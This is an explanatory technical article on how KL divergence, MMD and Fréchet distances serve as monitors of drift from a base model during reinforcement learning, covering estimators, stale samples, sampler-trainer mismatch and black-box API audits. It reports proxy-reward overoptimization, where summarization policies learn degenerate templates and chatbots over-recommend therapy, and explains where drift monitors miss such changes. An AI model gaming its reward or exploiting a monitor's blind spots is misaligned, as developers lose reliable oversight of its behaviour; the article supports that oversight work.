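# How reliable are divergence estimates as monitors of drift from a base model?

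## What is a drift monitor, and what distances does it compute?

A drift monitor is a running measurement of how far a generative model's outputs have moved from those of the model it started as, which is called the base model or reference model and written π0. Developers optimize the base model against a score, the reward, and end up with a different distribution over outputs, the optimized policy π. They usually do this through reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring outputs become more probable, or through best-of-n sampling, which leaves the weights unchanged, draws n outputs from the base model and keeps the one with the highest score. Any change in the distribution of outputs from π0 to π counts as drift, harmful or not. The monitor estimates a statistical distance between the two distributions, which for language models is most often the Kullback–Leibler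 (KL) divergence.

### A chatbot and its KL curve

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical case from the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with language models and chose between two replies at each turn. The researchers used these choices to train a preference model, a network that scores replies so that the gap between two scores predicts which reply people would pick. They then used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring replies more probable. The score is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the helpful and harmless behaviour they wanted. They subtracted from this score 0.001 times the KL divergence between the current policy and the initial one. The divergence typically stayed below 100, which made the penalty less than 0.1 points. The researchers tracked the divergence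 even though they thought the penalty might be wholly unnecessary.

Such a curve is worth watching because a reward model learns from a limited range of outputs, and its scores are reliable only within that range. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment of deep learning theory, the policy should not move so far that training optimizes the proxy "outside its reliable domain". Bai and colleagues tested for this by splitting their comparison data in half, training a preference model on each half, then optimizing the chatbot against one model and scoring it with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores. In general, according to Lambert's *Over Optimization*, optimizing a proxy first improves the true objective and then makes it worse. For example, at an earlier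 stage of the Anthropic project, many policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues also found that reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence for much of training, and they hoped such regularities would help detect unexpected behaviours as they emerged.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes a more drastic case, a series of summarization policies optimized increasingly strongly against one reward model. Human labelers preferred summaries from the lightly optimized policies to those from the starting model. This preference fell with further optimization, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human judgement. At a KL of 250, the policy used one template for nearly every summary, with "postponees" for "postpones" and "pls halp" at the end. The summaries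 still conveyed the rough gist of the posts.

Practitioners now routinely monitor KL divergence from the base model during training. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, tells students that a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* lists the mean reward and the KL divergence from the reference model as the first metrics to check, and the company's training library logs this divergence by default. According to Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the log also includes the KL divergence between consecutive versions of the policy. This measures the size of a training step, so it can stay tiny while many small steps move the policy far from the base model.

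The penalty is becoming less common. Lambert lists several training recipes from 2026 that drop it, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3. The Kimi K3 recipe keeps no reference policy, so the divergence curve can't be computed. Developers who drop the penalty but keep the curve measure drift without penalizing it.

### KL divergence and total variation

The KL divergence of π from π0 is the average, over outputs y drawn from π, of the log-ratio ln π(y) − ln π0(y):

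KL(π‖π0) = Σ_y π(y) ln [π(y) / π0(y)]

KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. Suppose the base chatbot recommends therapy in 10% of its replies to complaints, and training raises the share to 50% and changes nothing else. Then KL(π‖π0) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51 nats. The reverse divergence, KL(π0‖π), averages over the base model's outputs and is about 0.37 nats.

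The two directions differ sharply in extreme cases. If the trained chatbot recommends therapy every time, KL(π‖π0) is ln 10, about 2.3 nats, while KL(π0‖π) is infinite, because the base model sometimes writes replies that the trained one never would. A monitor based on KL(π‖π0) therefore responds strongly to new kinds of output but only mildly to the disappearance of old ones. The names for the directions are inconsistent, so it is safer to write out the formula. Lambert calls KL(π‖π0) the reverse KL, while *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with random rewards, calls it the forward KL.

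Total variation is half the sum of |π(y) − π0(y)| over all outputs. It ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the largest gap between the probabilities the two models assign to any one kind of output. In the therapy example it is 0.4, so no kind of reply has become more than 40 percentage points more or less common. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation never exceeds the square root of half the KL divergence in nats.

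### From whole replies to single tokens

Nobody can sum over all possible replies. A language model, however, writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a reply y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

ln [π(y) / π0(y)] = Σ_t ln [π(y_t | y_<t) / π0(y_t | y_<t)]

Here y_<t stands for the prefix, everything written before position t. Now hold a prefix fixed and average one term of the sum over the next token, drawn from π. The result is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at that prefix. Averaging over the prefixes as well gives the chain rule, which *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) states in this form:

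KL(π‖π0) = Σ_t E_{y_<t ∼ π} [ KL( π(· | y_<t) ‖ π0(· | y_<t) ) ]

The sequence-level KL is the expected sum of next-token KLs. Each next-token KL is a finite sum over the vocabulary, so a computer can calculate it exactly. The average over prefixes has to be estimated by sampling in practice because, as Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, the set of possible strings is infinite. The code in Lambert's lecture generates replies from the policy, scores every token under both models and adds up the differences. The noise in the result depends on the estimator.

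The prefixes in the formula come from the optimized policy, π, so prefixes that π no longer produces contribute nothing, however differently the two models would behave after them. Hugging Face's trainer sums the per-token values over the reply when it computes the penalty, whereas *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a language model for catalyst research, divides the sum by the number of tokens. Both results are called KL, but they differ by a factor equal to the number of tokens in the reply. For a 200-token reply with a divergence of 0.05 nats at each token, the sum, or sequence-level KL, is 10 nats and the per-token average is 0.05 nats. The usual figure is also an average over a set of prompts, so a different set can give a different reading for the same pair of models.

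### How much is a nat?

The divergence from the base model, in nats, is easy to calculate exactly when the new model is the base model restricted to some event, such as "the reply recommends therapy". Suppose the base model produces such replies with probability 1/n. The new model produces only these replies, in their old proportions, so each becomes n times as probable as before. Every reply the new model can give therefore has a log-ratio of ln n, and the divergence, which is the average log-ratio over those replies, is also ln n.

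*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) derives this result and adds that no model that always satisfies the event has a smaller KL divergence from π0. For any such model p, KL(p‖π0) equals ln n plus the divergence of p from the restricted model, and that divergence cannot be negative.

The scale is therefore logarithmic, and a small KL can allow a surprisingly large change in behavior. For n = 100 the KL is 4.6 nats, or 0.023 nats per token over a 200-token reply. That is enough for a model to produce only the kind of output that used to appear once in a hundred tries. For one in a million, the KL is 13.8 nats. A reading of 100 nats, the upper end of what Bai and colleagues typically saw, would be enough to make an event with a base probability of about one in 10^43 happen every time. The reading doesn't identify the event, so a chatbot that has switched to British spelling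 could have the same KL as one that has started flattering its users.

### Distances computed from samples

The KL divergence needs probabilities, but other distances need only a set of outputs from each model. They usually begin with an embedding, a vector of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text or an image. Two differently worded replies that both suggest seeing a therapist should get similar vectors, and a reply full of Python code should get one farther away.

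Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares average similarities. One picks a kernel k, a function that scores how alike two items are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/γ²), where x and y are embeddings and the bandwidth γ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. With N samples x from one model and M samples y from the other, the estimate is

MMD² = (1/N²) Σ_i Σ_j k(x_i, x_j) + (1/M²) Σ_i Σ_j k(y_i, y_j) − (2/NM) Σ_i Σ_j k(x_i, y_j)

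This estimate of MMD² adds the average similarities within each sample and subtracts twice the average similarity between the samples. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, note that this version is biased, and that leaving out each item's similarity to itself removes the bias. For example, suppose the kernel k is 1 when two replies agree on whether to recommend therapy and 0 when they do not. If 10% of replies from one model and 50% from the other recommend therapy, the true MMD² is 0.82 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.32. This kernel ignores everything else about the replies. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) includes a more realistic version, with a Gaussian kernel on sentence embeddings. This version resets the bandwidth for every comparison to the median distance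 between the vectors being compared, so two readings are not quite on the same scale.

The Fréchet distance takes a shortcut. One fits a Gaussian to each set of embeddings, with means μ and μ0 and covariance matrices C and C0, and computes

d² = ‖μ − μ0‖² + Tr(C + C0 − 2(C C0)^½)

The first term measures how far the centre has shifted and the second how much the spread has changed. If each embedding is a single number, and the mean moves from 0 to 3 while the standard deviation grows from 1 to 2, then d² = 9 + 1 = 10. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced the distance for judging image generators. It used embeddings from the Inception image network, so the distance is called the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). *Performance Drift Detection in Machine Learning as a Service* (2026) uses the same formula as a drift score for streams of incoming data. The distance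 depends only on means and covariances, so it is zero for two quite different sets of embeddings that share both.

Sampled readings are rarely exactly zero even when nothing has changed, so the usual way to decide whether a reading is more than noise is a two-sample test. A common version pools the two samples, randomly splits the pool in two many times, and recomputes the distance for each split. These distances approximate the null distribution, which is the distribution of readings when both samples come from the same source. If the actual reading is far into the upper tail of this distribution, the test detects a difference. The test's power is the probability that it detects a difference when one exists.

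### Who can compute what

Access to the models determines which of these distances can be computed. Developers who train a model have the probabilities from both π and π0, so they can estimate the KL divergence directly.

An outside auditor may have the probabilities of only one model. For instance, the auditor may run an open-weight reference model, π0, locally and compare it with a commercial service, π, whose provider claims to run the same model. The KL divergence is E_π[ln π(y)] − E_π[ln π0(y)]. The auditor can estimate the second average by scoring the service's replies under the reference model, but can't estimate the first without the service's probabilities. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test that needs only the reference model's probabilities. For each prompt, the auditor draws one reply from the service and many from the reference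 model, typically 100 according to *DiFR* (2025), scores them all under the reference model, and checks where the service's reply ranks. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely. The test judges whether the models differ but does not estimate the divergence in nats.

A monitor that has only samples can still compute MMD, the Fréchet distance and related distances. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) applies MMD to raw text rather than embeddings, using a kernel that counts the positions at which two strings match.

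Many users of commercial models are in this last position. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to several hundred models, return log-probabilities, and only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. *What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities* (Sneiderman, 2026) gives a vocabulary size of more than 200,000 tokens, so the top 20 are about 0.01% of it. O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model* reports that OpenAI returns no log-probabilities for its GPT-5 models and that Anthropic has never returned any. Google returned the top 20, although one developer complains in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash return none.

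Even a few probabilities can often reveal a small change to a model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues made 290 slightly altered versions of five open models, sent each the single letter "x" and compared the log-probabilities of the first token of the answer. A randomly chosen altered model got a higher reading than an unaltered one about 92% of the time, compared with 67% for the MMD test on text samples, where chance is 50%. Hourly checks for a year would cost 14 cents with the log-probability method and $146 with the MMD test.

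Samples can do better than that with well-chosen prompts. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied, so that a tiny change in the weights is enough to change which one is more likely. Using only output tokens, they matched the accuracy of methods that use log-probabilities. Both of these methods detect that a model has changed, but they don't measure how far it has moved.

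### What "high dimension" means here

With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, there are about 10^530 possible sequences of 100 tokens. Samples of a few thousand long replies from two models will therefore seldom have a reply in common, so counting how often each reply occurs is almost useless for estimating the distance between the models. KL estimation avoids this problem because each model can compute the probability of any given string, even one that appears only once.

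For embeddings, dimension means the length of the vector. It is far smaller than the space of texts, but still large enough to make distributions hard to estimate. *Towards Data Drift Monitoring for Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) describes accurately modeling the distribution of embeddings beyond a few hundred dimensions as challenging, and instead treats each dimension separately, which discards the correlations between them. The Inception vectors used to compute FID have 2,048 entries, so their covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct numbers to estimate from the sample.

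### Three questions for any reading

A drift monitor's reading is an estimate, and it may not be close to the true distance. Amini and colleagues point out that the simplest sample estimate of KL can be negative, though the true divergence never is.

Even a perfectly estimated distance can fail to reflect a change in the model. With the yes-or-no therapy kernel, MMD would stay the same if the chatbot began to insult people but its share of therapy advice didn't change. The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so any difference makes it positive, but the ln n arithmetic shows that it can still be very small. An accurate estimate also doesn't guarantee that a test would detect the change. Reddi and colleagues show that MMD can be easy to estimate but hard to distinguish from zero.

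The last question is whether the change matters, which can't be determined from the distance alone. Lambert shows the log of a reinforcement learning run on OLMo-2-7B, an open model, with the KL penalty switched off. The KL to the reference model rises and then fluctuates, while the reward, which is based on a program's checks, keeps rising. He calls this pattern healthy. In the summarization experiments the KL also rose, but the summaries degraded into text like "pls halp".

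## How accurate are KL estimates when both models' probabilities can be read?

Even with exact probabilities from both models, a developer has to estimate the KL divergence from a limited sample of replies, and the common estimators use that sample in different ways. All of them assume that π produced the replies and that the recorded probabilities are the ones it sampled from, but training systems often break both assumptions.

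### k1, the plain log-ratio

The simplest estimator, k1, is the log-ratio ln π(y) − ln π0(y) for one reply y sampled from π. The KL divergence is the average of k1 over replies sampled from π, so the mean of k1 over a batch is an unbiased estimate, meaning its errors average out to zero over many batches.

A single k1 value is negative whenever the sampled reply is more probable under π0 than under π. If training raises the share of the chatbot's replies that recommend therapy from 10% to 50%, k1 is 1.61 for a reply that recommends therapy and −0.59 for any other. The two average to the true KL of 0.51 nats, though half the values are negative.

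A batch average can also be negative, especially when the drift is small. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, gives the example of two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0.1 apart. The true KL is 0.005, and the standard deviation of k1 is 0.1, which is 20 times as large. The mean of 100 samples still has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it falls below zero about 31% of the time. A dip below zero in the KL curve early in training may therefore be ordinary noise.

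### k3, which cannot go negative

Schulman's note is also the origin of k3, which many training libraries now use. It relies on a control variate, a quantity with a known average that one adds to a noisy estimate to cancel some of the noise. Let r = π0(y)/π(y). Averaged over replies from π, this ratio is

Σ_y π(y) · π0(y)/π(y) = Σ_y π0(y) = 1

so r − 1 averages to zero, and adding any multiple of it to k1 leaves the mean unchanged. It also tends to be high when k1 is low. Since k1 is −ln r, adding it once gives

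k3 = (r − 1) − ln r

The logarithm of a positive number x is never more than x − 1, so k3 is never negative. In the therapy example, k3 is 0.81 when r is 0.2 and 0.21 when r is 1.8. Both estimators have a mean of 0.51, but the standard deviation is 1.10 for k1 and 0.30 for k3. For Schulman's two normal distributions, the standard deviation is 20 times the true KL for k1 and 1.42 times for k3, so k1 would need about 200 times as many samples for the same precision. When the means are a full unit apart, the standard deviation drops only from 2 times the true KL to 1.7 times.

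At larger distances, k3 can be much worse than k1. Amini and colleagues show that the covariance between the log-ratio and r − 1 is minus the sum of the two KL divergences, KL(π‖π0) and KL(π0‖π), so k3 has a lower variance than k1 only if the variance of r is less than twice that sum. Replies that are likely under π0 but very unlikely under π have very large values of r, and a few of them are enough to push the variance of r above this limit.

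Suppose there are only two possible replies, A and B. The optimized policy gives them probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, and the base model gives each 0.5. The true KL is 0.999 ln(0.999/0.5) + 0.001 ln(0.001/0.5), or 0.685 nats. The estimators give these values:

| Reply | Probability under π | k1 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.999 | 0.692 | 0.193 |
| B | 0.001 | −6.21 | about 493 |

Both columns average 0.685. But in 90% of batches of 100 samples, B never appears, and k1 is 0.692 (1% too high) while k3 is 0.193 (72% too low). In another 9% of batches, B appears once, which lowers k1 to 0.62 and raises k3 to 5.1. So k3 is unbiased here but almost never close to the true value. Its curve would stay low and occasionally spike.

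When some replies are missing from the sample, the average of r falls below 1 by roughly the probability π0 gives to those replies, and k3 underestimates the KL by about the same amount. Here B has a base probability of 0.5, so k3 is about 0.5 too low. If π can't produce the missing replies at all, more sampling doesn't help. For a chatbot that now always recommends therapy, the KL is 2.30 nats, but k3 is 1.40 on every reply. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, warn of severe bias and infinite variance in such cases and reject the general claim that k3 is the better estimator.

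### Averaging over the whole vocabulary

At every position, a language model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and k1 uses only the one for the token that came up. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator of Amini and colleagues uses them all. It treats a sampled reply as a list of prefixes, computes the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each prefix, and adds up the results:

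Σ_t KL( π(· | y_<t) ‖ π0(· | y_<t) )

By the chain rule, the expected value of this sum is KL(π‖π0), so the estimator is unbiased. Each term is a true divergence, so the sum is never negative. If A and B in the example above are single tokens, the estimator returns 0.685 whether A or B is sampled.

The name comes from the Rao–Blackwell theorem in statistics. The variance of k1 at one position comes partly from differences between prefixes and partly from the random choice of the next token after a given prefix. Replacing k1 with its exact average over that choice removes the second part and leaves the first unchanged, so the variance at that position cannot rise.

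Amini and colleagues also state that the Rao-Blackwellized estimate's variance is no greater than k1's for the sum over a whole reply. This guarantee holds for each token, but for a whole reply it is only likely to hold. Suppose π writes "a1" or "b1" with probability 0.5 each, and π0 writes "a1" with probability 0.3, "a2" with 0.3 and "b1" with 0.4. Then k1 is 0.51 for "a1" and 0.22 for "b1", while the Rao-Blackwellized estimate is 0.71 and 0.02. Both average 0.37, but the variance is 0.021 for k1 and 0.120 for the Rao-Blackwellized estimate. Because π starts with "a" less often than π0 does, the first token of "a1" has a negative log-ratio, which partly offsets the large positive one on the second token. The Rao-Blackwellized estimate replaces the first token's log-ratio with its average under π, which removes this offset.

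The extra arithmetic is minor, because the model has to compute the full set of probabilities anyway to sample. Memory is more of an obstacle. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026), a study of training one model to imitate another, notes that a naive implementation stores arrays whose size is the number of replies times their length times the vocabulary size. Eight replies of 4,000 tokens with a vocabulary of 200,000 would need 6.4 billion numbers for each model. The study's code processes the vocabulary in slices and keeps only running totals, which gives the same exact value without storing the full arrays.

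### A test on film reviews

Amini and colleagues compared the estimators on a small language model. Their base model was GPT-2, trained further on IMDB film reviews. They tuned it towards positive reviews with direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies, and used a sentiment classifier to pick the better one. They then prompted the tuned model with the first two to eight tokens of each of 512 reviews and drew 4,000 continuations per prompt, so they could repeat each estimate many times and measure its spread. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of each estimator's readings in nats.

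| Estimator | One sample per prompt | Ten samples per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| k3 | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| k1 plus the best multiple of r − 1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Rao-Blackwellized | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

Each reading is an average over all 512 prompts, so even k1 with one sample per prompt has an error of only about 2%. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator roughly halves the variance, as doubling the number of samples would. Either is accurate enough for monitoring a curve near 7 nats. The third row shows that choosing the multiple of r − 1 carefully avoids the harm done by k3 but gives no visible improvement over k1.

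Amini and colleagues attribute the low mean of the k3 estimates to numerical instability in computing r − 1. They attribute the large spread to rare samples in the tail, often negative reviews that were probable before tuning and hardly ever appear afterwards, so that r is huge when one does. They note that the variance can be unbounded for some prompts. The example with A and B suggests another cause of the low mean. If about half of the base model's probability lay on reviews too rare to appear among 4,000 samples, the k3 estimate would be about half a nat too low, close to the actual shortfall of 0.48.

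This result applies to k3 computed on whole replies. Training code usually computes k3 for each token and adds up the values, which keeps small differences from multiplying across the reply. If the log-ratio is −0.05 at each of 200 tokens, k1 is −10 and k3 computed on the whole reply is e^10 − 1 − 10, or about 22,000. The token-level k3 values add up to only about 0.25. A single token whose probability under π has fallen close to zero can still cause a spike.

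Language models that don't write from left to right have no convenient token-level KL estimate. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), which deals with such models, found the exponential term in k3 too unstable and used k2 instead. k2, also from Schulman's note, is half the square of the log-ratio. It approximates the KL well when the distributions are close. Its bias is 0.2% for normal distributions 0.1 standard deviations apart, but 25% when they are 1 apart. If a model now always does what the base model did once in a hundred tries, the KL is 4.6 nats, but k2 gives 10.6. This makes k2 a poor choice for monitoring drift over whole replies, though it can be useful as a penalty.

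### Samples from an older policy

Reinforcement learning systems often generate a large batch of replies and then update the model several times on it, or generate replies on separate machines that receive new weights only occasionally. By the time a monitor scores the replies, π has moved on. Let μ be the distribution that actually produced them. The average of k1 is then

E_μ[ln π(y) − ln π0(y)] = KL(μ‖π0) − KL(μ‖π)

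which is the drift of the old policy minus its distance from the new one. Suppose the chatbot recommended therapy in 30% of replies when it generated the batch and has reached 50% since. The old policy was 0.15 nats from the base model and the new one is 0.51 nats away, but k1 averages 0.07, which is lower than either. With replies from the base model itself, the reading is −0.37, and it becomes more negative the further π moves away from them.

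A clearly negative k1 average over a large batch is a sign that something is wrong. k3 can't give this sign because it is never negative. On replies from the base model it averages 0.27, which is a plausible number but not the KL divergence in either direction. *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a documentation page for the machine learning library PyTorch, states that k3 remains nonnegative but no longer estimates either KL when the tokens come from any model other than the one the estimator assumes.

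The standard correction is importance weighting, which multiplies each sample's value by π(y)/μ(y) so that replies that have become more common count for more. In the therapy example, the weights are 0.5/0.3 for replies that recommend therapy and 0.5/0.7 for the others, and the weighted average of k1 is again 0.51. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report for an open-weight model, applies this correction to k3, multiplying the value at each token by the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one.

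A token-level weight corrects the probability of the next token after a given prefix. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the prefixes still appear as often as the old policy generates them. Correcting the prefixes as well means multiplying the token ratios across the whole reply. If each of 200 tokens has become 5% more probable, the product is about 17,000, and one such reply can dominate a batch. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comedy of Estimators* that the resulting variance makes whole-reply weights impractical for long replies.

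Even with token-level weights, a batch provides less information as the policies separate. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model on arithmetic puzzles while the sampler kept its initial parameters for all 40 training steps. They tracked the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative as the weighted batch. It fell below half the batch size at step 11, when the average log-ratio between trainer and sampler was only −0.15 nats per token.

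Li and colleagues also observed collapses that KL measured on old prefixes did not detect. In one setting, they applied their own corrections to each token but never refreshed the sampler. Two of three runs ended with lower accuracy than the untrained model and answers of only about 26 tokens. On the stale sampler's prefixes, the KL between these collapsed models and normally trained ones stayed at the level of random variation between two normal runs, because the change had begun on prefixes that the sampler never produced. In replies sampled from the collapsed models themselves, about 90% of the KL from the initial model came from tokens to which the initial model gave a probability below 0.001, up from at most 14% before the collapses.

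Drawing a fresh batch from the current policy just for the monitor avoids all of these problems but requires some extra generation. It also makes clear which policy the estimate describes, which can be uncertain in large systems. According to *GLM-5* (2026), the report on another open-weight model, the sampler may receive new weights several times while generating one long reply, so tracking the exact old policy would take too many resources to be practical. The GLM-5 recipe instead uses the probabilities recorded during generation, even though this introduces some bias.

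### Temperature and top-p sampling

A mismatch can arise even when the sampler has the current weights, because generation settings alter the distribution. Temperature raises every probability to a fixed power and rescales, so low settings make likely tokens even more likely. Top-p sampling keeps only as many of the most probable tokens as it needs to reach a total probability of p, then rescales. If the monitor takes its log-probabilities from the unaltered model, it averages the correct quantity over samples from the altered distribution instead of the model's own.

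Suppose that at some position π gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while π0 gives each 0.5. The KL is 0.37 nats. With top-p at 0.9, the sampler only ever picks the first token, where the unaltered probabilities give a k1 of 0.59 and a k3 of 0.14. Using the truncated distribution for π, which correctly describes what the sampler does, gives a KL of ln 2, or 0.69, from the unaltered base model. If π0 is also restricted to the first token, the KL is zero. All of these figures describe the same two models, so a KL reading means little unless the report also gives the sampling settings and says which models they apply to.

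DeepSeek-V3.2 stores the set of tokens that the sampler allowed at each position and restricts the trained policy to the same set during training, which solves the mismatch between the sampler and the trainer. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also warns that full-vocabulary probabilities in the trainer would not reflect the sampler's truncation. Anyone building a monitor must still choose settings for the base model, and the natural choice is the settings it had in use.

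Li and colleagues list further mismatches of this kind. Some samplers report log-probabilities from a different distribution than the one they sampled from. If a system turns tokens into text and back, it may split the text differently and score a sequence the model never generated. Systems that filter replies by reward, or defer long ones to a later batch, leave the monitor with an unrepresentative sample. The remedies are to record probabilities from the distribution actually used, pass on tokens instead of text, and measure drift before any filtering.

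### Same weights, different software

Most systems generate replies with an inference engine, a program built for speed, and compute updates with a separate training program. The two can assign different probabilities to a token even when the weights are identical. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a long sum affects the result. The two programs add in different orders and often use different code for the same operation. The gap is largest in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts. A rounding error can change which expert is chosen, and the two computations then diverge. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) identifies this routing as the main source of the mismatch in its own mixture-of-experts model. Yu and colleagues measured differences with a far heavier tail in such a model than in a dense one, where every token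 uses all the weights.

Recent measurements of the gap between sampler and trainer differ by a factor of about a hundred. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a median KL of 0.00022 nats per token, or 0.04 nats over a 200-token reply, when the trainer repeats the sampler's truncation and choice of experts. Li and colleagues used a sampler that stored its weights in 8 bits to save time, and found a gap of about 0.02 nats per token, which added up to 8.9 nats on long replies. This gap stayed at the same level throughout training.

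How much this affects the KL estimate depends on which program supplies the probabilities. If the trainer scores the replies under both models, the rounding errors are the same on both sides at the start, and the estimate for an unchanged model is zero. But if a monitor took π's probabilities from the 8-bit sampler and π0's from the trainer, it would show nearly 9 nats on long replies before any training. By the arithmetic in the previous section, 9 nats is enough to turn a one-in-8,000 behavior into a certainty. The safe course is to score both models with the same program at the same precision, although the estimate then describes the trainer's version of π rather than the one that users of the 8-bit sampler would get.

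Averages can also hide large disagreements on single tokens. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that the mean gap between the trainer's and the inference engine's log-probabilities was small in each training batch of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but the largest gap was often close to 1.0. The paper also describes an inference engine whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. A larger mixture-of-experts model trained with a standard engine improved until step 280, and then its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255. With the exact engine, its reward kept improving and reached 0.753.

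KL curves gave little warning of a similar failure in the smaller model. Its reward dropped from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, while k1 and k3 stayed nearly flat and close to their values in the run with the exact engine. Positive and negative values of k1 cancelled within each batch. These curves compared the current policy with the one just before it, so the experiment doesn't show whether KL against the base model would have risen. It does show that a bias in the updates too small to affect the KL between successive policies can accumulate until the model fails.

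Importance weights can correct for the software gap in principle, but rare, large disagreements make the weights noisy. For a trained mixture-of-experts model, Yu and colleagues calculated that exact weighting raises an upper bound on the squared error of the update more than twentyfold. Developers therefore cap the weights or drop tokens whose weights are extreme. Capping stabilizes training, but a monitor that reuses the capped weights leaves out part of the disagreement it is supposed to measure.

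### Why an accurate reading can make a bad penalty

Many developers use the same formula for the KL curve and for the penalty meant to limit drift. The curve should be close to the true KL, but the penalty needs the right gradient, which is the direction and rate at which the KL changes as the weights change. Shah and colleagues show that a formula that gives an unbiased estimate of the KL can still give a biased gradient.

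Changing the weights changes the KL because it changes both the log-ratio of each reply and the chance of drawing that reply. Developers can put a KL estimate into the training objective in two places, and each accounts for only one of these effects. If they subtract the estimate from the reward, the software treats it as a fixed score and adjusts only the chance of drawing each reply. If they add it to the loss, which the software differentiates, the software adjusts only the estimate's values on the replies already drawn.

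With k1 in the loss, what is left is nothing. The base model's probability doesn't depend on the weights, so the gradient of k1 is the gradient of ln π(y), and its average over replies from π is

Σ_y π(y) ∇ ln π(y) = Σ_y ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ_y π(y) = ∇1 = 0

On average, this penalty has no effect on the policy, whatever its coefficient, and only adds noise. Putting k1 in the reward leaves this effect out of the gradient, but because the effect averages to exactly zero, the gradient is still correct.

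When 50% of the therapy chatbot's replies are therapy replies, the true KL rises at a rate of 2.20 nats per unit of that share. The table shows the average gradient that each of the four combinations gives for this chatbot, and the outcome when Shah and colleagues used that combination to train 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems, with fresh samples throughout.

| Estimator and placement | Average gradient at a 50% share (correct value 2.20) | Training runs of Shah and colleagues |
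|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 2.20 | stable |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | unstable |
| k3 in the reward | 0.60 | collapse |
| k3 in the loss | 1.60 | stable |

With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every penalty strength they tried. They suggest high bias and variance as the reason, and the chatbot example shows how large the bias can get. k3 is largest on replies that are common under π0 but have become very rare under π, so subtracting it from the reward penalises those replies most and can make them even rarer. In the example, once the share of therapy replies passes about 73%, the average gradient changes sign and the penalty pushes the policy further from the base model.

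With k3 in the loss, as in the widely used GRPO, the average gradient at each token is that of the reverse divergence, KL(π0‖π). This still pulls the policy back towards the base model, but with a different force. Liu and colleagues compare the strength of the pull on a single reply, which should grow with the log-ratio. With k3 in the loss, it levels off when π makes a reply far more probable than π0 does, and explodes when π makes one far less probable. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, k1 in the reward gave better models. For Qwen2.5-7B at the weakest penalty, its average relative gain over k3 in the loss was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. With samples from an older policy, none of the four combinations has an unbiased gradient, though the same two remained stable.

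Several methods correct the gradient while keeping the KL estimate accurate. Liu and colleagues prove that k2 in the loss has the same gradient as k1 in the reward when the samples are fresh, even though k2 is a biased estimate of KL. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) uses an estimator called k3+, which has the value of k3 and the gradient of k2. The importance weight in DeepSeek-V3.2 also corrects the gradient, because it changes with the model's parameters and so restores the effect that k3 in the loss omits. In the therapy example, it adds the missing 0.60 to 1.60. For longer replies, it makes this correction separately for each next-token choice and leaves out each token's influence on later prefixes.

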